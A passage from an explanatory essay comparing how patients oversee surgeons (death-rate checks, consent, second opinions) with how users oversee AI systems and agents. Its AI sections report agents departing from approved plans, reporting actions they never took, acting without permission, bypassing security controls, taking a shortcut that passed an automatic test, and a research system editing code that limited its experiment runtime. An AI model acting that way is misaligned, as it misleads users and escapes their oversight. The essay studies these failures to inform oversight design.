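| 6 or more | 0.6% | 37% |
| 5 or more | 2.4% | 56% |

Even the lower limit, five deaths, would miss 44% of the dangerous surgeons. It would also flag about 18 surgeons who had done nothing wrong, if nearly all of the 742 colon cancer surgeons in the data were average and had 55 cases each. Those false alarms might be acceptable if a flag led only to a colleague quietly reading the case notes. But according to Harrison and colleagues, the official process can quickly end in suspension, which is a good reason to set the limit high.

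Death rates were no better at identifying poor surgeons in the other operations. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the median surgeon had 23 cases, too few to give even a 20% chance of detecting a 30-day death rate four times the national one. A death rate also reveals less about a surgeon when the operation is safer. Hip replacement has a death rate of 0.4%, and at the average caseload fewer than 20 in 100 surgeons with five times that rate would stand out. In thyroid and weight-loss surgery, fewer than one patient in a thousand dies in hospital, and Harrison and colleagues think a surgeon is unlikely to do enough of these operations in an entire career for a rate five times the average to show up reliably.

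### Why "within the expected range" is weak evidence

Across all six kinds of operation, every surgeon but one was classed as acceptable in the published results. This would be reassuring if the check usually caught dangerous surgeons.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 colon surgeons have a patient death rate of 9% and the rest have a rate of 3%. A check with 20% power flags 10 of the 50 and passes the other 40, along with almost all of the 950 average surgeons. A patient who picks a surgeon at random has a 5% chance of getting one with the 9% rate. Picking only from surgeons who pass the check cuts this to about 4%. A hospital that relied on this check alone would have close to nominal control over its surgeons' skill, however carefully it compiled the figures.

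Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that happen more often, such as complications or readmissions. Suppose 20% of patients normally have a complication and a poor surgeon's rate is double that. Over 55 operations, we would expect 11 complications from an average surgeon and 22 from the poor one, and the same kind of control limit would catch the poor surgeon almost 90% of the time. However, people can disagree about what counts as a complication, and the surgical team may influence what gets recorded. For rare events, Harrison and colleagues would look mainly at whole hospitals, which have enough cases, although one bad surgeon among several good ones could go unnoticed. They also favour following results case by case, so that a decline shows up before the end of a three-year reporting period.

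Much of England's detailed data on consultants' performance goes to doctors. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether England had a single public repository of such data, the health minister pointed to a platform with over 6,000 clinical measures, available to 10,000 NHS clinicians (Merron, *Hospitals*, April 2026). Surgeons can see their own results there and use them in appraisals, according to Getting It Right First Time's *NCIP data now refreshed up to March 2026*. Colleagues can probably interpret such figures better than patients can, but patients then have to trust the profession to act on them.

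### Does publication make surgeons refuse risky patients?

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. In a New York survey reviewed in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017), 67% of heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because of their ratings. In Pennsylvania, 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on such patients, and 59% of cardiologists said they had more difficulty finding them a surgeon. A more recent review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, calls this risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended consequence of public reporting.

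Records of actual bypass operations don't fit the surveys well. New York published its first figures for hospitals in 1990 and for surgeons in 1991. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of high-risk patients who had bypass surgery in the state rose from 804 to 1,391. Shahian and colleagues found no compelling evidence of risk aversion in heart surgery in such data, though they add that totals may not reflect decisions about individual patients. The surveys and the totals could both be right, because a surgeon who turned away a single patient in a year counts towards the 67%, and another surgeon may well have accepted that patient. In one New York study, surgeons with better results tended to operate on the riskier patients, so some refusals may even have helped the patients.

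The evidence for harm is stronger for coronary angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery from inside. Shahian and colleagues describe a study comparing heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published results, with those in six northeastern states that didn't. In the publishing states, patients' odds of receiving the procedure were 19% lower and their odds of dying in hospital were 21% higher. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who hadn't had the procedure. States differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if doctors were avoiding the sickest patients.

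Studies that include only treated patients can miss this harm because they leave out the people whom doctors turned away. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by following everyone in a national audit of English bowel cancer patients, whether or not they had surgery. It covered 111,431 patients diagnosed between April 2011 and March 2015, some before surgeons' outcomes were first published and some after.

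| | Before June 2013 | After June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Predicted deaths, planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths, planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths, emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Vallance and colleagues detected no increase in English surgeons refusing risky patients. They also found no sign of gaming, such as relabelling planned operations as urgent to keep them out of the published figures. An earlier study of New York attributed about 40% of the fall in risk-adjusted bypass deaths to gaming. In England, audit staff enter the clinical data and individual surgeons cannot edit it, which may explain some of the difference.

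Deaths after planned surgery fell faster than the existing trend, while deaths after emergency surgery, which the published figures leave out, didn't fall. This suggests that publication helped, but anything else that improved planned surgery from mid-2013 would have produced the same pattern. Vallance and colleagues suggest that surgeons felt more responsible and that whole teams prepared patients more carefully. If so, publication worked because surgeons knew that others would see their results, even though the figures had too little statistical power to identify surgeons with poor results. Vallance and colleagues warn that this low power could make people complacent.

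There is less reason to think that publication helps patients choose. In a 2011 survey of New York cardiologists, also in the review by Shahian and colleagues, 94% knew of the state's report cards on heart surgeons. But 71% had not discussed them with any patient, and 75% said the cards had little or no effect on which surgeons they recommended.

### How many clean tests does an AI system need?

A surgeon with no deaths in 55 operations could still have a true death rate well above the national 3%. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, or about 5.5% for this surgeon. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered a particular harm.

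People can get past this limit with an AI system by testing it thousands of times. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials with no failures. This method works only for tasks where someone knows the right answers and can mark the results.

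The trials must be independent, which 3,000 versions of the same question are not. They must also resemble the work the system will do. A law firm that tests a model on 3,000 standard leases learns little about how the model handles an unusual lease with a page missing. After the test, clients may bring stranger documents as they come to trust the system, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version. Choosing good test cases is probably harder than running enough of them.

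*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score depends on what counts as success. The researchers, from Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from about 80% to 92%. All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to do the tasks.

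Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. But 73% of wrong answers across the exam came from problems with visual perception, so someone who needs a model to read diagrams should expect worse results than the overall score implies. Clustered errors also weaken the rule of three. If a model had passed all 544 questions, the rule would put its failure rate below 0.6%. If the variants in each family tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent trials is closer to 136, and the bound rises to 2.2%.

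Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and its scores are not failure rates for everyday use. It also consists of single questions, whereas an AI agent may have to take dozens of correct steps in a row. Anyone choosing a model would do better to collect cases from their own work, run each one several times, and count how many the model gets right every time.

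### Records that include someone else's corrections

Even a long record of the right kind of work can mislead if somebody corrected the mistakes before anyone counted them. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In his worked example, an AI system gets 66.7% of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The success rate after review is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90,

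which makes the system look 35% better than it is. Suppose its own success rate then falls to 50%. The rate after review falls only to 85%, so a manager who sees just the finished work may not notice that the system now fails half the time. If the manager takes the good results as a reason to drop the review, the success rate goes straight to 50%.

Azevedo proposes using a system's uncorrected results to decide how much freedom it gets. His evidence comes from a mathematical model and simulations, not observations of real organisations, and a real reviewer may not catch a steady share of errors or may add new ones. But corrected results still hide some of the system's errors if the reviewer catches any. Harrison and colleagues note a similar problem in surgery, where a poor surgeon may be hard to identify if colleagues compensate. A patient who will be treated by the same team can reasonably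 rely on the team's corrected record, but someone deciding whether an expert can work unsupervised needs to know what happened before anyone stepped in. That requires keeping the first drafts and logging every correction.

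## Approving the work: informed consent and permission prompts

A patient who has chosen a surgeon still has to agree to the operation. Some AI agents stop and ask before they delete a file or send an email. In both cases, someone who can't evaluate the work has to approve or refuse it.

### What a surgeon must tell the patient

For a long time, British law mostly let doctors decide how much to tell patients. A doctor who kept quiet about a risk was normally safe from a negligence claim if a responsible body of other doctors would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

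Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and they face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan thought the risk of serious injury was very small, and that women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulder got stuck, and he has cerebral palsy because he lacked oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to free him.

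The court found for Montgomery and held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Kerr and Reed said that materiality cannot be reduced to a percentage, and that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding the patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. There are exceptions for emergencies, for patients who don't want to know, and for cases where disclosure would seriously damage the patient's health.

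Consent respects the patient's right to choose, and it may also stop a medical error. The case shows how different these two purposes are. McLellan would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. She estimated 3.9 kg, but that was the weight at 38 weeks, and she planned to induce the birth five days later, when the estimate would have passed 4 kg. Nobody could expect a patient to find that mistake. Yet a frank conversation about the risk would probably have prevented the injury, because Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean. Consent would have given her effective control by letting her weigh the risk herself, without having to check the doctor's calculations.

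Patients still see only the options that the doctor thinks worth offering. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments but judges only four reasonable. The doctor need not mention the other six if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. This spares patients a lot of useless information, but they can't use the consent process to catch a mistake in drawing up the list.

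### What patients understand when they agree

Most research on whether people understand what they have agreed to comes from clinical trials. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants' knowledge instead of asking whether they felt informed, and the results varied widely.

| What participants should have known | Lowest result | Highest result |
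|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 63% | 100% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 54% | 96% |
| Chance decided which treatment they got | 10% | 96% |
| The risks or side effects | 7% | 100% |

Both 100% results come from a study that let people look up the answers in the consent form. The time between consent and testing also varied widely, reaching five years in one study, so some of the low scores may reflect forgetting. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) found better understanding of the basics in a larger analysis, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*. They pooled 103 studies and estimated that about 75% of participants understood that taking part was voluntary, and 76% that they could withdraw.

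People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study reviewed by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 51% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on a test. Doctors therefore learn little when patients say they understand.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients in ordinary care probably understand no more than trial participants, who may get fuller explanations. The surgical evidence is weaker but also suggests poor understanding. Kurt, Ucar and Atac (2016), in *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention?*, questioned 400 patients at a hospital in Ankara on the third day after surgery. Of these, 78% knew the name of their disease but only 26% knew the name of their operation, though patients can agree sensibly to an operation whose name they later forget.

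A more serious problem is that doctors sometimes leave out the risks altogether. In a small survey at one hospital in Lahore, *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients*, nearly every file contained a signed form, but only 8% of patients had heard about any risks, so a hospital that only counted signatures would have missed the problem. *Anesthesiologist to Patient Communication*, a review of anaesthetists' conversations with patients, includes a study of 91 consultations with parents of children about to have an anaesthetic. The anaesthetists mentioned no risks in 27 of them and serious risks in only four.

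Better forms help somewhat. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* compares standard forms with ones written for a particular operation. In a British project with 160 orthopaedic patients, adding such a form raised understanding from under 60% to just over 80%. A computer-based consent system at an American hospital raised it from 50% to 60%. Neither study was randomised. The one randomised trial, of 100 men having prostate surgery, found that the special form gave patients a more accurate idea of how often surgeons have to operate again, but didn't improve their understanding of how likely their symptoms were to get better. Forms can probably correct particular misunderstandings, but there is little reason to think they enable patients to check a surgeon's judgement.

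### Would knowing more help?

Doctors who become patients know far more than anyone could learn from a consent form. If patients miss out on the right care because they lack medical knowledge, these doctors should get noticeably better care than other patients.

Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, tested this with births in California and Texas. Their main Californian sample covered about 580,000 first births between 1996 and 2005 in families where at least one parent had a college degree, including 3,286 births to physicians. American obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. But some Californian hospitals belong to health insurers, which bear the cost of the operation and pay most of their doctors a salary, so the financial incentive there runs the other way. These were the caesarean rates before any adjustment:

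| | Physician mothers | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Most hospitals | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| Insurer-owned hospitals | 31.0% | 26.1% |

Johnson and Rehavi found that in most hospitals, mothers who were physicians had a caesarean rate 2.1 percentage points lower than other mothers (7% in relative terms), after adjusting for age, health and other differences. The whole gap came from caesareans that doctors decided on after labour had begun, which were 11% less common among physician mothers, so the gap wasn't simply due to physicians being keener to try a vaginal birth. Other mothers' rate was almost 5 points lower in insurer-owned hospitals than elsewhere, while physicians' adjusted rate was about the same in both types of hospital. Physician mothers also had fewer infections and serious tears.

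The Texas data, which include the mothers' specialties, count against the explanation that obstetricians just treat colleagues better. Physicians in fields relevant to childbirth or surgery had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-physicians, but for other physicians the gap was only about 1 point. The comparison between hospitals is less certain because it rests on only 520 physician births in insurer-owned hospitals.

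Johnson and Rehavi also offer a model of how a patient's knowledge might work. Obstetricians can't be sure which patients know enough to recognise bad advice, and they dislike being caught giving it. In the simplest version, the obstetrician lowers the threshold for recommending a caesarean by

(1 − p) × π ÷ 2p,

where π is the extra profit from the operation and p is the chance, in the obstetrician's estimation, that the patient is informed. If p is 0.1, the threshold falls by 4.5π. If p is 0.5, it falls by only 0.5π, and if p is 1, it doesn't move. Much of the protection thus comes from the mere possibility that the patient knows. If that is right, a lay patient who asks specific questions may gain something even when she can't judge the answers, at least until the obstetrician realises this.

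Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, asked how much better care could get if patients knew as much as doctors. They used ten years of records from the US military's health system to compare the care physicians received with the care other officers received, and did the same for their families. They chose treatments with fairly clear medical guidelines, including some that patients get too often and some they get too rarely. If physicians just preferred less treatment, they would get less of both kinds. The table gives results for the physicians themselves.

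| Care | Recommended rate | Typical rate | Difference for physicians (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean, all births | 10–15% | 31.0% | −1.7, not significant |
| Chest X-ray before low-risk surgery | 0% | 9.6% | −2.2 |
| Any unnecessary test before low-risk surgery | 0% | 35.1% | −0.5, not significant |
| All recommended yearly diabetes checks | 100% | 57.8% | +0.6, not significant |
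| Statins for at least 80% of the year, heart patients | 100% | 46.7% | −1.7, not significant |
| Share of days covered by blood pressure medicine, first year | 100% | 72.3% | +1.9 |

The diabetes estimate is imprecise, but even at the top of its 95% confidence interval, over 30% of diabetic physicians would miss some recommended checks. Frakes and colleagues conclude that patients' ignorance explains only a small part of the gap between the care people get and the care guidelines recommend.

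The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they differ mainly in what they compare the effect with. Frakes and colleagues found 15% fewer caesareans among physician mothers in births where doctors have more discretion, and 6% fewer among physicians' family members across all births. Johnson and Rehavi's estimate falls between those figures. Cutting a 30% caesarean rate by a tenth brings it to 27%, which matters to the women who avoid major surgery. But the World Health Organization's range is 10–15%, so this closes at most a fifth of the gap.

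Medical knowledge may also help a patient more in childbirth than in most other care. She is awake, guidelines on when to stop labour are often vague, and she has a strong reason to object to an operation she doesn't need. Patients have little reason to argue about a blood test before eye surgery, especially when it is free, as in the military system. Remembering to take a statin every day depends more on habit than on knowledge.

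The papers do disagree about financial incentives. Military doctors are salaried, while civilian doctors who treat military patients more often earn a fee for each service, so the knowledge of patients who are physicians should have mattered more with civilian doctors. Frakes and colleagues found no such pattern. They also acknowledge that their "upper bound" may not hold if all patients become much better informed, since that might change doctors' habits even if a few well-informed patients do not. Still, if a medical degree makes this little difference, we can't expect a conversation before surgery to make a patient good at catching a surgeon's errors.

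### When an AI agent asks for permission

Companies that sell AI agents often present the permission prompt as the user's safeguard. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", since the agent would ask before taking consequential actions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that the prompt is not enough, because users can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers tend to provide the buttons and neglect these other conditions, partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

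Such an account can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

Looking only at the result can be just as misleading. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers gave an agent data on how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the data for each fly and then for the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The biologists discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. A user asked to approve the final figures would have had no reason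 to refuse.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly about coding, and found 6,623 descriptions of agents doing delegated work in ways the user hadn't wanted. In 11.5% of these, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, often from a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it reported actions it had not taken. In 4.2%, users complained that an agent had done something consequential without asking, and in 1.2%, that it had asked unnecessarily. These are shares of complaints, and people may not bother to post about a tedious prompt.

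Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five of 23 kinds of failure. The failures users considered most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. They rated bypassing security controls as the most serious and unnecessary requests for permission as among the least serious. This is a problem for anyone relying on permission prompts, because an agent that bypasses a control is unlikely to say so when it asks for approval.

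People are nevertheless delegating more work to AI. Mittal and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that the share of interactions in which users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. These figures don't measure whether users read the requests they approved.

Even an exact approval rate would not show whether users stop harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two users each approve 95% of them. The first refuses all 20 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones. The second clicks at random, stops only one harmful request on average, and so has almost no effective control. A company could tell the two apart with a seeded test, in which it inserts simulated harmful requests that do nothing if approved and counts how many each user approves.

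### Why users stop reading, and what larger decisions change

Reading permission requests carefully prevents little harm for the time it takes when nearly every request is fine. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day, one in 400 is harmful, and a user needs a minute to read each one properly. She will read for 400 minutes, almost seven hours over ten working days, for every harmful request that appears. If she recognises half of them, she spends more than 13 hours reading for each one she stops. Unless preventing the harm is worth that much of her time, she is right to stop reading. This is the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for a principal with a good subordinate and many decisions.

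She may also stop reading the requests without deciding to. Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents encourage this automation complacency. A request usually arrives in the middle of a task she wants finished, and to judge it she would have to reconstruct what the agent has been doing. People also tend to follow an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Professionals are susceptible too. In 2022 a Citigroup trader overrode a pop-up full of warnings and released a mistaken sell order.

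The user could spend the same 40 minutes a day on four decisions, giving each ten minutes. Mittal and colleagues recommend moving toward fewer, longer decisions like these. An agent could show its plan before starting, or rehearse the whole task without carrying it out, so that the user can catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. During the work, it would return to her only when the terms of the job changed. Surgical consent already works this way, since the patient agrees to the operation as a whole rather than to each incision.

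Users are more likely to miss a dangerous detail when it is part of a larger plan than when the agent asks about it separately. A plan also protects the user only if the agent keeps to it, and the Reddit complaints suggest that agents often don't. Passi and Singh recommend that users set boundaries before the work starts, such as which folders the agent may open and how much computing time it may use, and require separate approval for consequential steps. The agent must not be able to alter those boundaries. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, the system tried to edit the code that limited how long its experiments could run.

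Mittal and colleagues recommend plan previews but didn't test whether users who approve plans catch more errors than users who approve single actions. Based on the arithmetic, users who approve plans could catch more if they spend the extra time reading.

### Decisions on which the layperson is the authority

Some parts of a decision don't require expertise. Kerr and Reed discuss an Australian case in which an operation carried a risk of blindness in one eye, and the patient was already blind in the other. A surgeon can estimate how likely the damage is, but the patient knows better what it would mean for her life. Lady Hale made a similar point in her supporting judgment in Montgomery's case. One woman may value a natural birth enough to accept extra risk, while another may give it up to avoid the risk.

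Users of AI agents have the same kind of authority. Someone who can't read code still knows whether she is willing to have messages sent in her name, how much she wants to spend and which files she needs to keep. But she can use that knowledge only if the agent's request describes the consequences of the action. She can make an informed decision about whether the agent may permanently delete the only copy of last year's invoices, provided the description is true, but if she sees only the line of code that would delete them, she can do little but trust the agent.

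A veto of this kind requires much less understanding than checking the work, but it does require some. Frakes and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which only 19% of patients with colorectal cancer understood that chemotherapy was unlikely to cure them. Patients who accept months of side effects in the hope of a cure haven't decided whether they would accept them just to live longer. Before relying on a patient's consent, a doctor could ask her to explain in her own words what the treatment is for, what might go wrong and what else she could choose. Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean, and been given one, if someone had told her the risk of a vaginal birth.

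## Getting a second opinion

A patient who can't judge a surgeon's advice can take it to another surgeon, who may notice a mistake. Surgeons who expect patients to get a second opinion may also be less likely to recommend unnecessary operations. Economists have mostly studied whether second opinions deter such dishonest advice, while medical researchers have counted how often the second doctor disagrees with the first.

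### How many patients have to ask

Second opinions deter cheating only if enough patients seek them, but patients have little reason to seek them unless some doctors cheat. *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods* (Sülzle and Wambach, 2002) models this problem. Each patient has a minor or a major problem. The doctor always knows which, but may tell a patient with a minor problem that it is major. Prices are fixed. A patient who is told her problem is major can accept the treatment or visit a second doctor, whose recommendation she then accepts.

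Suppose that half of all patients have a major problem. The minor treatment costs the doctor 10 and sells for 50, and the major treatment costs 100 and sells for 100. Each visit costs the patient 5 in time and trouble. An honest doctor earns 40 on a minor problem. A doctor who bills it as major earns 90 if the patient accepts and nothing if she leaves, so cheating earns more on average when patients accept more than 44% of the time.

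A second visit could save the patient 50, so it is worth its cost of 5 only if it has at least a 10% chance of doing so. It saves money only if the first doctor lied and the second tells the truth. That is unlikely if doctors rarely lie, because the first diagnosis is probably correct, or if nearly all of them lie, because the second doctor will probably lie too. With these numbers, a second visit is worth making only when doctors cheat between 13% and 77% of patients with minor problems.

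The model has three equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody can gain by acting differently.

| Equilibrium | Minor problems a doctor calls major | Patients who check a "major" diagnosis | Patients with minor problems who pay for the major treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cheats, nobody searches | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Less cheating, less search | 13% | 60% | 6% |
| More cheating, more search | 77% | 97% | 60% |

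When every doctor cheats, a second opinion is a waste of money, so no patient gets one and nothing deters the doctors. When cheating is fairly rare, 60% of the patients who are told their problem is major still get a second opinion. It takes that many to keep cheating rare because a doctor who cheats makes 90 if the patient stays and loses only the 40 that honesty would have earned if the patient leaves.

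Where cheating is common, almost every patient seeks a second opinion, yet most of those with minor problems still overpay. Doctors can't tell which patients are on a second visit, but they know that many are and that those patients will accept whatever they are told. Frequent second opinions can therefore be a sign that a market is working badly.

Sülzle and Wambach found that making patients pay more of the bill themselves can reduce or increase cheating by doctors, depending on which equilibrium the market is in. In this example, if an insurer that has been paying a fifth of the bill stops, cheating falls from 18% to 13% in the low-cheating equilibrium but rises from 70% to 77% in the high-cheating one. If the insurer paid half the bill, a second visit would never be worth its cost to the patient, and only the equilibrium in which everyone cheats would remain.

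In other models, second opinions fail for different reasons. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Alger and Salanié (2006) in which experts recommend the expensive treatment to everyone, because a client who knew her problem was minor could shop around for a better price. In a model by Baumann and Rasch (2023), doctors can make honest mistakes as well as cheat. If they get better at recognising minor problems, they may cheat more often, which can cancel out the benefit of better diagnosis.

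A model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), also in the review, deals with lazy experts instead of dishonest ones. Diagnosis takes effort that the client can't see, and there are so many possible treatments that a guess is almost certain to be wrong. Clients therefore keep asking until two experts recommend the same treatment, since two guesses would hardly ever match. The rule is sensible for a lay client, but it works only if the experts have no other reason to agree.

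### Laboratory markets, dentists and computer shops

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, tested a model similar to Sülzle and Wambach's in the laboratory. Experts had to solve the client's problem but earned more from the major treatment. Overtreatment fell significantly once clients could pay for a second opinion. When searching became cheaper, clients sought more second opinions, but overtreatment fell no further. The market as a whole gained only when searching was cheap, because otherwise the cost of the extra visits offset what clients and experts saved by avoiding needless treatment.

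Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had slight decay in the enamel between two teeth, which Swiss guidelines say dentists should leave alone. Four dentists who advised the researchers had examined him and agreed that he needed no treatment for it. He brought the same x-ray to every visit and asked for a check-up.

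Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six fillings each, and together named at least 13 different teeth. The average estimate was 535 Swiss francs. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment in about six working days on average, compared with almost ten for the others, as we would expect if some recommended treatment because they had free appointments.

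At half of the visits, the man mentioned that he had uploaded his x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. This made almost no difference overall. Without the hint, 26 of 90 dentists (29%) recommended fillings, compared with 24 of 90 (27%) with it. When he dressed as a student, the rate was 38% without the hint and 27% with it. When he wore an expensive suit and watch, it was 20% without the hint and 27% with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Dentists who heard the hint billed for unnecessary diagnostic work more often, at 18 visits compared with 9, though this could also be chance.

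The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect. With 90 visits in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The hint was also weak, since a dentist can't lose the filling work to a website. Some dentists may also have misread the x-ray, although Gottschalk and colleagues had chosen an easy case. A dentist who believes a tooth needs filling has no reason to change the recommendation just because someone else will look at the tooth.

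Even if second opinions don't make dentists more honest, they can help the patients who get them. If a healthy patient's first dentist recommends a filling, there is a 72% chance that the next one won't, assuming the two decide independently. Gottschalk and colleagues used the average estimate of 535 francs and the average check-up fee of 93 francs to calculate when a second visit is worth the fee. They found that it is if the patient's chance of needing a filling was below 47% before she saw any dentist. Adding 50 francs for her time and travel lowers the threshold to 32%.

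A study of computer repairs found a similar result. In *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021), undercover customers took computers with deliberately damaged memory to 103 German repair shops. Some mentioned no earlier opinion, some said another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, and some said another shop had called the computer irreparable. The shops fixed 76% of the computers when the customer mentioned no earlier opinion and 74% when the customer did, but the average price of a successful repair rose from €189 to €228. The increase was clearest when the reported diagnosis was wrong.

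Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shops may have assumed these customers were on their second visit and would accept any recommendation. Sülzle and Wambach make the same assumption in their model. Or the customers may have shown how little they knew by repeating a wrong diagnosis. In either case, a client probably does better not to mention the first opinion until the second expert has given a diagnosis and a price.

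Both field experiments measured what happens when a client mentions another expert. They don't show what would happen in a market where nobody could get a second opinion, because dentists and repair shops already know that any client may go elsewhere. In a German study of car repairs that comes closer to this question, Rasch and Waibel found that garages with more competitors nearby overcharged less. They argue that this is because customers could get a second opinion more easily. In Zurich, however, the number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. There is little evidence of deterrence in real markets, and a client shouldn't count on just mentioning another expert.

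### Why disagreement rates range from 1% to 88%

Advertisements for medical second opinions often rely on how frequently such opinions change a diagnosis. According to Mayo Clinic, as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion go home with a new or refined diagnosis. Its researchers studied 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to its general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. The clinic's doctors confirmed the original diagnosis in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and replaced it in 21%.

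At the other extreme, *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review* (Farooq, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2021) covers 4,239 tissue and cell samples that one institution re-examined in 2018 under a policy of reviewing every such case. The second pathologist seriously disagreed with the first in 4.7% of cases, but this changed the patient's care in only 1%.

The 88% figure for primary care includes vague diagnoses that a specialist "refined" by adding detail, and doctors often refer patients because the symptoms are puzzling. The 1% figure for pathology comes from routine checks, which include many samples that nobody had doubts about. The two figures therefore don't show how often primary care doctors and pathologists are wrong.

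Selection alone can make first diagnoses look much less accurate than they are. Suppose that doctors misdiagnose 50 of 1,000 patients. Because the misdiagnosed patients don't get better, 60% of them get a second opinion, compared with 10% of the rest. Thirty misdiagnosed patients and 95 correctly diagnosed ones then see a second doctor. If that doctor is always right, 24% of second opinions change the diagnosis, although the first doctors misdiagnosed only 5% of all patients.

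The results of second opinions depend on the patients' situation. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) followed 173 patients at a university hospital in Utrecht. Most had complaints such as tiredness or stomach pain, and 85% arrived without a diagnosis. The hospital made a new diagnosis in only 13% of cases. Of the 26 patients who already had a diagnosis, two received a different one. The Utrecht patients had usually already seen a specialist, whereas Mayo Clinic's came from primary care, so fewer easy mistakes were left to find.

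The rate of disagreement also depends on how a study defines it. *Second opinion pathologic review is a patient safety mechanism* describes 2,718 cases that pathologists at a cancer centre reviewed in one month. It reports a major discrepancy, meaning a change that could have affected care, in 6.2% of cases. The comparable figure from Farooq and colleagues is 4.7%, not 1%.

Some striking figures also have a narrower basis than they appear to. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies of patients who sought second opinions themselves, reports that discrepancies could have a major impact in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from one lung cancer study, in which 53 of 91 discrepancies could have had such an impact. The study had about 190 patients, so at most about 28% of them were affected.

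### A different answer may not be a better one

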